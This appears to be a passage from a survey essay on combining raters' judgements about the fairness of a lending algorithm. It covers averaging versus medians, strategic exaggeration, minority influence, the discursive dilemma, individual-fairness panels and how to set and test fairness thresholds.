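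Borowiecki and Law's main examples are music competitions. At the 1980 Chopin Competition in Warsaw, Ivo Pogorelich's unconventional playing split the jury, and he was eliminated before the final. The pianist Martha Argerich resigned from the jury in protest. Borowiecki and Law argue that when experts disagree about the standard itself, the same scores may look like manipulation or error to one observer and like a sincere minority view to another. Much the same is true of fairness ratings.

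Asking raters for their criterion weights as well as their scores can help identify exaggerated ratings. R5's stated weights of 0.9, 0.1 and 0 imply a rating of 0.25 for A and 0.78 for B, so R5's low rating of A fits a consistent view. No weights can produce R2's rating of 1.0 for A, because A's highest criterion score is 0.9. This mismatch justifies asking R2 for an explanation but not deleting the rating, as R2 might be thinking of a criterion that isn't on the list. A careful rater can still evade this check by inventing weights that match an exaggerated rating.

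Another option is to keep every rating but limit how much each can change the collective score. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) design rules, including one that generalises the median, under which no contributor can change a score by more than a fixed amount L. A low L protects an open online poll against fake or malicious raters. It also limits the influence of an honest rater with a serious objection, but nobody has to decide which ratings are sincere.

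Borowiecki and Law treat the choice of procedure as constitutional, meaning that people should choose the rules before they know which candidates and evaluators the rules will apply to. An assessor who writes the outlier rule after seeing R4's and R5's ratings is in effect choosing the verdict.

### Averaging across a majority and a minority

A minority can lose out under averaging even if nobody exaggerates. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examined a proposal based on the Moral Machine, an online survey that asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. The proposal was to estimate the weights each person places on the features of an outcome (their preference vector), average these vectors, and program the car to follow the average.

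In Feffer and colleagues' model, a minority makes up a share α < 1/2 of the population, and everyone within a group has the same vector of weights. Each vector has length 1, and weights may be negative. The options are random, and the difference between any two is equally likely to point in any direction, a condition called spherical symmetry. If the angle between the two groups' vectors is φ, the groups disagree about a random pair of options with probability φ/180°.

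With honest reports, the average vector lies between the two, at an angle ψ from the majority's:

tan ψ = α sin φ / (1 − α + α cos φ)

The minority wins a share ψ/φ of the disputed pairs. For two sizes of minority, this gives:

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Won by a 40% minority | Won by a 20% minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% | 18% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% | 16% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% | 12% |
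| 150° | 83% | 26% | 6% |

The minority always has less influence than is proportional to its size, and it has the least when the groups disagree most. Vectors that point in nearly opposite directions largely cancel out, and the remainder points in the majority's direction.

Strategic reporting makes matters worse for the minority. Whatever the minority reports, the majority can choose a report that puts the average exactly on its own true vector. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any equilibrium where neither group randomises. Such an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(α/(1 − α)), which is about 138° for a 40% minority. At larger angles, each group always has a reason to change its report in response to the other. Feffer and colleagues also argue informally that members need not collude if they know the sizes of the groups and the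 direction of the average.

The result is milder for honest raters when the vectors are fairness weights. These weights are never negative, so two people's vectors can't be more than 90° apart. They also sum to 1 instead of having length 1, which makes the vectors of people who concentrate on one criterion longer. If R1, R2 and R3 all held their group's average weights and R4 and R5 held theirs, the two groups would be 67° apart. Under averaging, the minority would then win about 48% of disputes over random pairs of algorithms, more than its 40% share. Rescaling both vectors to length 1 would cut this to 39%, so the choice of scale decides whether this minority, whose concerns are concentrated, gets more or less than its share.

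Feffer and colleagues consider two alternatives. Taking the median of each weight separately is strategy-proof for individuals, but in their model it lets the majority win every dispute even when everyone is honest. Using the weights of one person chosen at random is also strategy-proof, and it gives the minority its exact share on average. They report the objection that this method leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else, which is hard to accept for an important decision.

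### Proportional influence over many decisions

*The End Justifies the Mean* addresses the same problem and proposes the angular mean for honest reports. The angular mean minimises the sum of squared angles to people's vectors, weighted by group size, whereas the ordinary average minimises the weighted sum of squared distances. With two groups, the angular mean lies a fraction α of the way from the majority's vector to the minority's, so the minority wins exactly its share of disputes.

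The paper's main theorem shows that, for any number of groups, the angle between the angular mean and the vector of a group with share α is at most (1 − α) × 180°. Under spherical symmetry, the group therefore agrees with the collective ranking on at least a fraction α of all pairs. The ordinary average offers no such guarantee, and a minority directly opposed to the majority agrees with the resulting ranking on no pairs.

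These findings are consistent with Feffer and colleagues' results. The 2026 paper confirms their criticism of averaging, but its test is easier to pass because it counts all pairs, not only the disputed ones. At an angle of 120°, averaging sides with a 40% minority in just 34% of disputes, but that minority agrees with 56% of all the collective comparisons, which passes the 2026 test.

The new theorem also takes people's vectors as given, so it leaves the problem of exaggeration open. Suppose the groups are 90° apart and the minority's share is 40%. If both groups report honestly, the angular mean lies 36° from the majority's vector. If the majority instead reports a vector turned 60° further away from the minority, the reported vectors are 150° apart, and the angular mean lies 60° from the false report, exactly on the majority's true vector.

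The guarantee is also modest for small groups. The researchers tested the rules on survey data about self-driving cars, kidney allocation and food donation. People's vectors were so similar that the ordinary and angular means differed by at most slightly more than 1°. To create more disagreement, the researchers kept only the two features that divided people most. The guarantee then entitled each of the 404 kidney respondents to agree with the collective verdict on 0.25% of comparisons. The least satisfied person agreed on under 0.1% with the ordinary mean and about 0.8% with the angular mean, so both rules still overruled that person almost every time. A rule without fixed weights, which reduces people's influence each time they get their way, raised the figure to about 19%.

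A regulator who will apply one set of weights to hundreds of algorithms has reason to consider the angular mean. The assumption of spherical symmetry is doubtful in that setting, because gains on one fairness criterion often come with losses on another, but the rule stayed proportional when the researchers tried other distributions. A long-run guarantee is of little use to a lender choosing once between A and B, since one side will lose. The paper proves that no fixed set of weights can ensure every group its share within each batch of options.

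### Extra weight or a veto for the people affected

Averaging gives an outvoted minority some protection even when everyone exaggerates. In the equilibrium above, A scores 0.60 under averaging, which is closer to R4's and R5's views than the median of 0.66. Renault and Trannoy prove that switching from the median to averaging helps a minority if the minority is large enough or the majority's choice is bad enough for it. They also consider limits on votes. If nobody could report more than 0.9, the three raters who favour A could raise its score only to 0.54, and it would fail. But the limit raises an ethical problem, because the group could not give an algorithm a score of 1 even if every member thought it perfect.

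A more direct method is to give extra influence to the people the algorithm affects. The argument is that they have more at stake, since a refused applicant loses a home or a business, while most other raters lose nothing. Suppose R4 and R5 are applicants and the others are not. Counting their ratings twice lowers A's average from 0.536 to 0.464, which doesn't change the verdict. But it lowers A's median from 0.66 to 0.32, which changes the verdict to unfair.

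That jump is also an argument against extra weight. Doubling the weight of two people out of five gives them a majority of the influence and doubles the effect of any exaggeration in their ratings. Someone must also decide who counts as affected. Approved applicants who later default may suffer more than those the lender refused, and savers bear some of the losses. Renault and Trannoy's examples include countries where taxpayers choose which institutions receive part of their taxes, so people who pay more tax have more influence, which helps a rich minority more than a poor one.

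A veto goes further. If A and B each need a rating of at least 0.6 from both R4 and R5, A fails and B passes, whatever the other raters report. This suits the view that approval from people who bear no risk cannot make up for serious harm to those who do. It also gives the lender a reason to listen to the affected group before it finishes designing the algorithm.

But a veto rewards exaggeration more than any average does, since its holder can block an algorithm by reporting 0. Vetoes also become unworkable as more groups get them. If R1 represents creditworthy borrowers and also gets a veto, R1's rating of 0.56 blocks B, leaving the lender with no algorithm. That outcome is not neutral, because loan officers will keep making decisions that nobody has scored for fairness.

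The history of the minority veto shows why it matters who holds it. Common Cause, an American democratic-reform group, recounts that John C. Calhoun, a nineteenth-century champion of slavery, developed an influential theory of how democracies can protect minority interests. Calhoun wanted each major interest to be able to block the others, but the minority he had in mind was the slaveholding South, and enslaved people had no veto. A lender that gives a veto to an established applicants' association may likewise leave out the people its algorithm harms most.

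A suspensive veto avoids some of these problems. If the affected raters' average falls below a preset floor, say 0.4, the lender must publish their reasons, answer them and hold a second vote. R4 and R5 give A an average of 0.285, so A would go back for review, while B, at 0.765, would not. Affected raters could still trigger a review by exaggerating, but they would then have to defend their objection in public. Feffer and colleagues doubt that a better formula can reconcile conflicting values by itself, and call for channels where people can debate those values.

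## Conflicts between individual judgements and the collective verdict

A collective verdict can be open to challenge even when every rater is honest and no majority has overridden anyone. Suppose two raters assess an algorithm on demographic parity and equal opportunity. They have read different audit reports, so they disagree about the criterion scores as well as the weights:

| | Weights | Scores the rater believes | Rating |
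|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Rater 2 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.74 |
| Average weights and scores | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.6, both raters judge the algorithm fair, but applying their average weights to their average scores gives a collective verdict of "unfair". Averaging ratings and averaging weights give the same result only when the raters agree on the scores.

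### Agreement for opposed reasons

Even when all its members agree, a group may have reason not to follow them. Here, the raters would no longer agree if they learned which report was correct. If Rater 1's report is correct, Rater 2's rating falls to 0.26, and if Rater 2's report is correct, Rater 1's rating falls instead. The average falls to 0.5 in either case. Both raters would also choose this algorithm over one known to score 0.7 on both criteria, although the alternative would have the higher average rating whichever report is correct.

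This is the spurious unanimity that limits Harsanyi's theorem. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, illustrates it with a poor country deciding whether to build a bridge to a rich neighbour. One camp wants the bridge because it expects foreign goods and people to end a way of life it considers backward. The other wants it because it expects too little traffic to threaten that way of life. Everyone favours the bridge, but Mongin argues that an international organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to fund it.

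Mongin argues that anyone who adopts a group's preference needs a reason to do so. A preference is not itself a reason, because it may express only a taste or overlook important consequences. The reasons must therefore come from the group's members, and in cases of spurious unanimity those reasons conflict. He adds that this does not commit the observer to the opposite preference. In the example, his argument undermines the rating of 0.74 but does not establish that 0.5 is correct.

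Mongin discusses a theorem showing that always respecting unanimity limits how a group can combine its members' preferences. Suppose the members and the group all follow the standard theory of rational choice under uncertainty, which combines probabilities with values. If members differ in both, a group that respects every unanimous strict preference must copy one member's probabilities or one member's values. If it must also respect unanimous indifference, no rule meets all these conditions.

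The two raters illustrate the problem. Let w be the group's weight on demographic parity and p its probability that Rater 1's report is the correct one. The group's expected rating is then

0.5 + 1.2 × (w − 0.5) × (p − 0.5)

If w lies between the two raters' weights of 0.1 and 0.9, this formula reaches 0.74 only when w = 0.9 and p = 1, which is Rater 1's view, or when w = 0.1 and p = 0, which is Rater 2's. Any compromise on weights or beliefs gives a lower rating than the 0.74 both raters gave.

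Mongin considers a weaker principle, under which unanimity binds the group only if members also agree on the probabilities and values behind their preference. This avoids the theorem, but he finds the principle unconvincing because even agreement on probabilities can mislead. He shows this with balls drawn from an urn, and the same could happen in an audit. Suppose two inspectors each check one group's files for a coding error that lowers scores. Each set of files has a 10% chance of containing the error, independently of the other. The algorithm treats the groups equally if the error affects both or neither.

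An inspector who finds the error in one group thinks the other group has probably escaped it, so reports a 90% chance of unequal treatment. An inspector who finds nothing reports a 10% chance. If both report 90%, both must have found the error, which means the algorithm treats the groups equally. Averaging their reports would still give a 90% chance of unequal treatment. Mongin notes that the individuals would correct themselves if they heard each other's conclusions.

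This is another reason to let raters compare their evidence and then rate again. Doing so could show that their original agreement was right. If each rater is right about the criterion they care about most, the true score on both criteria is 0.8, and both raters should rate the algorithm at 0.8.

### Majorities that contradict each other

Raters can share all the evidence and still produce an incoherent verdict. Suppose they agree that a fair algorithm must pass both criteria, but they differ on how large a gap between groups is acceptable:

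| | Passes demographic parity | Passes equal opportunity | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but majorities find that the algorithm passes each of the two tests and also that it is unfair. Kornhauser and Sager described this problem in 1986 for panels of judges, who may find by majority that a contract existed and that the defendant broke it, but also that the defendant is not liable. The philosopher Philip Pettit called the general version the discursive dilemma.

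Adding a criterion can make the contradiction worse. If three raters each fail the algorithm on a different one of three criteria, the algorithm passes every criterion by two votes to one, yet all three raters judge it unfair. Their unanimity is spurious in Mongin's sense, because each rater has a different reason, which the other two reject.

Christian List and Pettit proved in 2002 that replacing majority voting with another rule does not remove the difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives four conditions for their theorem. Two are universal domain and anonymity, applied here to judgements. The other two are:

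- Collective rationality: the group's judgements, like each rater's, are consistent and complete, so it accepts either each statement or its negation.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a statement depends only on who accepts that statement, and in the same way for every statement.

No rule meets all four when a group judges two independent statements and their combination, such as "passes both".

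The table above is enough to prove this for three raters. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of people who accept a statement matters. Two raters accept "passes demographic parity", two accept "passes equal opportunity" and two accept "does not pass both", so the group must accept all three statements or none of them. Accepting all three is inconsistent. Accepting none is also inconsistent, because the group must then accept the negations, which are that the algorithm fails each test and that it passes both.

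For a larger odd number of raters, we can add pairs in which one person passes the algorithm on everything and the other fails it on everything. Each pair raises all three counts equally, so the same argument applies. With an even number, the raters need only split evenly on one criterion, because the group would then have to treat "passes" and "does not pass" alike.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Arrow's theorem is a special case of a more general theorem of this type. Ratings avoid the contradiction if everyone uses weighted sums of agreed scores, but this exception does not cover a requirement to pass both tests, which is not a weighted sum.

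### Voting on the criteria or on the verdict

The two most common responses each give up one of the conditions. In a premise-based procedure, the group takes a majority vote on each criterion and deduces the verdict from the results, so it judges the algorithm in the table fair. This gives up systematicity, because the group no longer decides the verdict by counting who accepts it. In a conclusion-based procedure, the group votes only on the verdict, so it judges the algorithm unfair. This gives up completeness, because the group has no view on either criterion.

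If there is a correct answer on each criterion, the procedures make different mistakes. Suppose three raters each have a 70% chance of being right about each criterion, and all their errors are independent. The chance of a correct verdict is then:

| The algorithm really passes | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both criteria | 61% | 49% |
| One criterion | 83% | 89% |
| Neither | 95% | 98% |

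The conclusion-based procedure rejects more unfair algorithms, but also more fair ones. As the panel grows, the premise-based procedure becomes almost certain to be right in all three cases. The conclusion-based procedure becomes almost certain to reject an algorithm that passes both tests, because each rater has only a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of calling it fair.

Like the jury theorem, this comparison applies more to factual questions, such as whether the approval gap exceeds 5%, than to judgements about how large a gap to tolerate.

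A premise-based verdict also gives the lender reasons. If the group finds that an algorithm fails on equal opportunity, engineers know what to improve, which they couldn't learn from a vote of "unfair" alone. But the procedure rewards misreporting. Rater 2 considers the algorithm unfair and can get that verdict by falsely answering "no" on demographic parity. In a conclusion-based vote, a rater who cares only about the verdict has no reason to lie.

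Premise-based voting also requires raters to share a list of criteria and a rule for combining them. If panel members create their own criteria, as many participants in the Glasgow studies did, they can still vote on the verdict but have no common premises to vote on.

Other responses have drawbacks too:

- A sequential procedure votes on the statements in a fixed order and lets earlier results settle later ones. If the group votes on demographic parity and then on the verdict, it must conclude that the algorithm fails on equal opportunity, although two of the three raters disagree. Whoever sets the order can control the outcome.
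- A supermajority rule accepts a statement only if enough people support it. With two criteria, any share above two-thirds prevents contradictions. On a panel of three this means unanimity, so the group in the table would reach no conclusion about anything.
- A distance-based rule picks the consistent set of answers that requires the fewest changes to the raters' answers. In the table, each rater's own set requires four changes, so there is a three-way tie in which one set says "fair" and two say "unfair".

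In *Egalitarian Judgment Aggregation*, Botan, de Haan and colleagues (2021) question the focus on majorities. One of their rules minimises the number of collective answers that the least satisfied person disagrees with. Another makes everyone's number of disagreements as equal as possible. They prove that no rule can achieve both aims and that a rule achieving either one is open to strategic manipulation.

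Equalising disagreement can also produce strange verdicts that contradict an answer every rater gave. Suppose one rater passes an algorithm on both demographic parity and equal opportunity, and another passes it only on equal opportunity. Under the equalising rule, the group concludes that the algorithm passes on demographic parity, fails on equal opportunity and is unfair. Each rater disagrees with the group on two of the three answers, including equal opportunity, on which both had passed the algorithm.

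### Panels that compare two applicants

So far the raters have judged the algorithm as a whole, but a favourable verdict does not show that the lender treated every applicant fairly. For example, a lender can meet demographic parity while approving the wrong people in one group, and a creditworthy applicant whom it refused would still have good reason to complain.

In *An Algorithmic Framework for Fairness Elicitation*, Jung, Kearns and colleagues (2020) ask a panel about such complaints directly. They assume that people often cannot define fairness but can recognise unfairness in particular cases. Each panel member sees pairs of people and chooses one of four answers for each pair: the algorithm must treat them the same, must treat the first at least as well as the second, must treat the second at least as well as the first, or may treat them differently. "Treatment" means the probability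 of a favourable decision.

The method then looks for the most accurate model that respects these answers, with two kinds of leeway. It ignores gaps in probability up to a tolerance γ. It also limits the average remaining violation to a budget η, where each pair contributes

share of the panel making the demand × (gap − γ)

or zero if the gap is within the tolerance. Suppose an algorithm approves Ben with probability 0.8 and Ana with probability 0.5, and 60% of the panel says that it should treat Ana at least as well as Ben. With a tolerance of 0.1, the violation is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. If this is the only violation among 100 comparisons, the average is 0.0012. A budget of 0.01 would therefore allow it, so Ana would have no remedy even though most of the panel took her side.

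Jung and colleagues tried the method with 43 undergraduates. Each saw 50 random pairs of defendants from the COMPAS data and said whether the two should get the same prediction. Enforcing some students' demands for equal treatment barely reduced the model's accuracy, while enforcing others' made it little better than guessing. The number of demands explained only part of this difference. Among students who each made about 16, the resulting error rates still differed by nearly eight percentage points.

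Together the students made 1,432 demands. The researchers could match the accuracy of an unconstrained model while violating the average demand by only about 25%, and they concluded that only roughly a quarter of the demands were hard to satisfy without losing accuracy. That is encouraging for the designer, but the model would treat the defendants in that quarter in a way that a panel member had called unfair. The students also had no stake in the decisions, and Jung and colleagues warn against using the students' answers to change COMPAS.

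### Combining several auditors' objections

*Monotone Individual Fairness* (Bechavod, 2024) studies panels that review a lender's decisions as they happen. Each auditor has an implicit tolerance for every pair of applicants and objects if the gap in their approval probabilities exceeds it. A rule then decides whether the panel upholds the complaint. Bechavod's main requirement is that this rule be monotone, meaning an extra objection can never cause the panel to dismiss a complaint it would otherwise have upheld.

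Suppose five auditors would accept gaps of up to 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50 between Ana and Ben. At a gap of 0.25, the three strictest object. Whenever an auditor objects, all the stricter ones do too, so only six patterns of objection are possible instead of 32. Bechavod proves that every monotone rule therefore follows a single auditor on each pair:

| A complaint succeeds if | Largest gap the panel allows |
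|---|---|
| Anyone objects | 0.05 |
| A majority objects | 0.20 |
| At least four object | 0.30 |
| Everyone objects | 0.50 |

The deciding auditor can change from pair to pair, because someone who is strict about income may be lenient about employment history. Rules can also give auditors different powers. In one of Bechavod's examples, a complaint succeeds if a particular auditor objects or if at least four of the five do.

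The panel can still miss shared complaints if each auditor reports only one objection. Suppose three auditors all object to the treatment of Ana, but each reports a different problem instead. No pair would then have the two objections needed for a majority. Bechavod compares this to Condorcet's paradox and notes that most rules require auditors to list every objection. An auditor with a veto needs to report only one objection.

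Majority demands on different pairs can also produce an outcome that few auditors intended. Suppose one auditor wants the lender to treat Ana, Ben and Cleo alike, a second wants this only for Ana and Ben, and a third only for Ben and Cleo. Majorities support equal treatment for Ana and Ben and for Ben and Cleo, but not for Ana and Cleo. This has the same structure as the discursive dilemma, but it is less damaging because the lack of a majority for Ana and Cleo permits the lender to treat them differently without requiring it. The lender can meet both demands by treating all three applicants alike, although only one auditor asked for that.

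Bechavod's learning algorithm uses the panel's objections to improve the model. Over T batches of applicants, the number of batches with a violation grows at most in proportion to T^(3/4), so the share of batches with a violation shrinks towards zero. This guarantee applies to the long run and provides no remedy for an applicant whom the lender wronged in an early batch.

### Do individual and group fairness conflict?

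A lender might worry that satisfying the auditors will undo its progress on group criteria. Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two approaches do not rest on opposed principles. Both can express the idea that like cases deserve like treatment, and both can express the idea that people should not suffer for circumstances beyond their control. The real disagreement is about why groups differ in the data:

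| Why the groups differ | Matching form of individual fairness | Matching form of group fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Compare applicants' records as they stand | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Adjust records for group disadvantage, then compare | Demographic parity |

Binns imagines a bank whose records show that women repaid less often than men. The bank discovers that its clerks were more lenient with men who missed deadlines, and that women were more likely to be single parents with unpredictable expenses. If it considers these causes unjust, it can adjust the women's records before comparing applicants or require demographic parity. Under either policy, a man may complain that he lost a loan to a less qualified woman. If the bank attributes the gap to personal choices, it can compare the raw records or require equal calibration.

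In the running example, rater R1 gives most weight to calibration and rater R5 to demographic parity, possibly because they have different beliefs about why the groups' repayment rates differ. Evidence about the causes might bring their views closer together, though they could still disagree about which causes are unjust.

Binns's argument shows that the principles of individual and group fairness are compatible, but it doesn't show that a test for one can replace a test for the other. Even if a lender and its auditors agreed that unjust structures explain the whole gap between groups, the lender could meet demographic parity by choosing women at random. Only a comparison of individual applicants would reveal the random selection.

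Binns also points out that individual fairness does not treat people fully as individuals. A model gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features, so it still generalises. Someone who believes that every applicant deserves a judgement on their own circumstances has a reason to ask for human review or to oppose using the model.

### Fleisher's objections to individual fairness

In *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, Fleisher (2021) argues that treating similar people similarly is at best a necessary condition of fairness. A college that rejects every applicant treats them all alike, but capable applicants could still complain of unfairness. The panels described above have the same weakness, since an algorithm can satisfy every demand for equal treatment by giving everyone the same chance.

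One reply is that such a college is unjust but not unfair. Jung and colleagues take a similar view and recount a remark by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. After the campus protests at Columbia University in the 1960s, he reportedly said that the police had treated him unjustly by hitting him without provocation, but not unfairly, because they were doing the same to everyone else. Fleisher responds that fairness often requires a justification for how we treat someone, not only a comparison with others. He adds that a notion of fairness that permits clearly wrong decisions would be of little use for making algorithms more ethical.

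Fleisher also objects that averaging a panel's opinions removes random errors but not shared ones. If every auditor sees applicants from one neighbourhood as 0.2 less similar to others than they are, a panel of a thousand will make the same mistake as a panel of five. He recommends checking the results against group criteria, which can reveal a bias that no single comparison would expose.

Individual fairness also depends on earlier moral judgements about which similarities matter. A university that favours white applicants because racism makes them more likely to succeed, and one that gives Black applicants extra points because of bias in the admissions test, can both claim to treat similar people similarly, so the formula cannot distinguish between them. Fleisher acknowledges the promising reply that a similarity measure can still be a useful way to combine moral judgements people have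 already made.

That reply works only if someone can build a consistent measure, and Fleisher doubts that this is always possible. He describes an admissions committee that cannot decide between Bridget, who has volunteered for charity, and Claire, who has won science competitions. Their grades and test scores are the same. The committee then learns that Claire has raised her test score from 1300 to 1320, but it still cannot decide, which seems reasonable even though her application has improved.

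No numerical scale can represent the committee's view. If being undecided between two applicants means that they are equally far from the ideal applicant, then Bridget is as far from the ideal as both the original Claire and the improved Claire. The two versions of Claire would then be equally far from the ideal, but the improved Claire is closer. Philosophers call values incommensurable when they have no common measure of this kind.

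Fleisher thinks that this objection largely does not apply to group criteria, because they do not require a measure of how similar two people are. It does apply to weighing several group criteria against each other. A rater might be undecided between algorithms A and B and remain undecided after engineers raise B's calibration score by 0.01. Fixed weights cannot represent this indecision if calibration has any weight.

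One response is to let raters give ranges of weights. Suppose a rater gives equal opportunity a weight of 0.2, demographic parity a weight between 0.3 and 0.4, and the remaining weight to calibration. At one end of the range A leads by 0.65 to 0.61, and at the other B leads by 0.64 to 0.58. Raising B's calibration score by 0.01 adds at most 0.005 to its rating, which is less than A's lead of 0.04, so the rater can consistently remain undecided.

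When raters are undecided about some pairs of algorithms, a group's verdicts can form a cycle if it ranks one algorithm as fairer than another whenever at least one rater thinks so and none thinks it is less fair. Hedden argues in *Parity and Pareto* that principles of this form produce cycles when values are incommensurable. For example, one rater may think algorithm K is fairer than L, a second that L is fairer than M, and a third that M is fairer than K. If each rater is undecided on the other two pairs, every algorithm beats another by one vote to none. The group can avoid the cycle by requiring that all the other raters find the winner at least as fair, but it will then often reach no decision.

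Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one useful tool among several. It is better for a lender to publish successful complaints separately and offer each person a remedy, even if the overall verdict is favourable. Adding the panel's result to the list of criteria, scored as the share of pairs without a successful complaint, would be simpler, but 20 successful complaints in 1,000 comparisons would still give a score of 0.98, so the wrongs would barely affect the verdict.

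### Evidence of fairness or a record of acceptance

A panel's verdict that an algorithm is fair could be evidence about a question with a correct answer, or a record of what the panel's members are prepared to accept. The procedure must meet different requirements under each interpretation.

If the verdict is evidence of whether the algorithm is fair, the raters must be competent and their errors must be reasonably independent. When raters are more often wrong than right, Condorcet's jury theorem implies that a majority is less reliable than a single rater. If five independent raters each have a 40% chance of being right, their majority is right only 32% of the time, and a larger panel does worse. Shared biases are a serious problem because a majority can amplify them in the same way. On this interpretation, an assessor should test raters on cases with known answers, where such cases exist,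 and examine the reasons behind any agreement. New evidence can also overturn the verdict, however many people supported it.

If the verdict records acceptance, the panel must have the authority to accept something on other people's behalf. Kenneth May's argument for majority rule fits this view because his conditions concern equal treatment of voters and options, not the accuracy of the outcome. The procedure must include the people who will live under the decision, count them equally or justify not doing so, and let them reconsider. A small expert panel might provide good evidence and still have no authority to accept a disparity for a whole population.

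Spurious unanimity is also less damaging on this interpretation. Mongin distinguishes the principle that a group should respect unanimous preferences from the principle of democratic sovereignty, under which political decisions are legitimate only if they originate in the people. If voters elect a president unanimously, the result is legitimate because they all voted for it, even if some voted strategically and preferred another candidate. Similarly, two raters who agree for opposed reasons can authorise a lender to use an algorithm, but their agreement is poor evidence that the algorithm is fair.

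A panel's acceptance of an algorithm does not remove the complaint of an applicant who never agreed to be bound by the panel's decision. Binns adds that people may reasonably dispute whether an organisation should have the power to make important decisions by algorithm at all. A panel that can only choose between A and B cannot express that objection, so a procedure meant to record acceptance should let raters reject both.

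A single assessment can combine the two interpretations by treating the criterion scores as evidence and the weights and tolerances as a matter of acceptance. In the running example, the lender could report that B scores 0.8 on demographic parity and that four of five raters accept it at a threshold of 0.6. The raters' votes alone cannot support the stronger claim that B is fair.

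## Setting the threshold and testing the verdict

A collective score becomes a verdict only when compared with a threshold. Under averaging, algorithm A scores 0.536 and algorithm B scores 0.66, so with a threshold of 0.6 the verdict is that A is unfair and B is fair. The running example has used 0.6 throughout without justification.

Ranking B above A requires no threshold, and it needs less comparability between raters than an absolute verdict does. But both algorithms might be unacceptable. A lender can partly address this by asking the panel to rate its current procedure too. If the loan officers' past decisions averaged 0.58, the lender could say that B is fairer than the current procedure and that A is not, though this would not show that the current procedure is acceptable.

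### Who should set the threshold

*EARN Fairness* notes that fairness thresholds have no universal standards. According to Luo and colleagues, experts usually follow a legal benchmark, such as a ratio of at least 80% between two groups' selection rates, or a common allowance of a 10% difference between groups. The two limits can coincide, as when a lender approves 50% of one group and 40% of the other, which gives a ratio of 80% and a gap of 10 percentage points.

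The lay participants in that study were mostly stricter. For the most popular pairings of a feature with an existing metric, they tolerated deviations of about 6% or less on average, including 6% for counterfactual fairness on age and 3.2% for equalized odds on foreign-worker status. Thresholds for metrics that participants devised themselves ranged much more widely, from 0.5% to 40%. Some participants began by demanding perfect fairness and relaxed that demand when they thought about what was feasible. Participants tolerated less unfairness where they expected more harm.

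If a criterion score is 1 minus the gap between groups, a tolerance of 6% means a pass mark of 0.94, which is much stricter than 0.6. But these participants set limits for one metric at a time. A threshold of 0.94 for a weighted sum of conflicting criteria might exclude every algorithm the lender could build.

Luo and colleagues attribute experts' wider tolerances to legal, operational and organisational constraints. The lender should explain such constraints to whoever sets the threshold, but it has an interest in a low one. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a division of labour for audits that would suit this decision. A regulator makes the value judgements, domain experts and affected people help it decide who counts as comparable, and an auditor does the calculations.

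Official thresholds can also lose their standing. The 80% ratio comes from American guidelines on employee selection. In 2026 the Justice Department announced an opinion that federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. Under those guidelines, employers could be liable for unequal outcomes whatever their likely intent. The law firm Ogletree reported that the government also planned to rescind parts of the selection guidelines, with final action projected for November 2026. An assessor who uses 80% should therefore be able to defend it on other grounds.

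### Why the threshold should come before the results

A lender that prefers A and has already seen that A scores 0.536 can announce a threshold of 0.5. *Fairness Hacking* (2023) compares such practices to p-hacking, in which researchers adjust an analysis until it gives the result they want. The paper recommends making these choices in advance and explaining any decision to dismiss a metric's results. *One Model Many Scores* (2023) shows that changing only the evaluation can greatly change the same model's score on a fairness metric.

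Jafta and colleagues suggest recording the choices in a time-stamped audit plan, much as medical researchers register a clinical trial before it starts. Someone who made the choices afterwards could often determine the verdict. For example, a regulator has to declare how finely outcomes may vary between areas for legitimate reasons, such as local labour markets. In their simulations of decisions about people in different neighbourhoods, the audit detected 46.6% of unfair systems with one declaration and 14.6% with another that allowed finer variation.

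Even a threshold set early needs to suit the population it will be applied to. Jafta and colleagues measured disparity by pairing people of similar merit from different areas and counting the pairs in which the person from the area with more of the protected group got the worse outcome. Chance alone produces some of these pairs, so even a fair system scores above zero, by an amount that depends on who lives where. The researchers set a threshold that only 5% of fair simulated cities exceeded. When they applied it to other fair cities, where outcomes clustered geographically for reasons other than unfairness, it flagged 21% of them as unfair. Recalculating the threshold for each city reduced this to 6.2%.

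They give two examples, chosen to illustrate the problem:

| | Fair city | Unfair city |
|---|---|---|
| Measured disparity | 0.0468 | 0.0405 |
| Borrowed threshold | 0.0441 | 0.0441 |
| City's own threshold | 0.0508 | 0.0396 |
| Verdict with the borrowed threshold | Unfair | Fair |
| Verdict with its own threshold | Fair | Unfair |

These thresholds apply to a measured disparity, where lower is better, and not to a collective rating. But the criterion scores behind a rating come from similar measurements, so they also vary by chance. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of discrimination by AI agents, points out that the four-fifths rule ignores sampling error. Suppose a lender has 20 applicants in each group and approves each applicant with probability one half. The lower approval rate will be less than 80% of the higher one more than 40% of the time, even though the lender treats both groups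 identically.

Passing a threshold can also be weak evidence of fairness. Jafta and colleagues' audit detected only 22.4% of unfair cities when the protected group's location had to be estimated. Narayanan (2025), in *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, argues that fairness metrics are at best diagnostics and should never be treated as constraints to satisfy. On that view, scoring below 0.6 is a reason to investigate A, but scoring above 0.6 does not establish that B is fair.

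### Testing the verdict on algorithm A

The verdict that A is unfair depends heavily on the threshold. A passes at any threshold up to 0.536 and B at any up to 0.66, so lowering the threshold from 0.6 to 0.5 reverses the verdict on A but not on B. Publishing both scores lets readers apply their own threshold.

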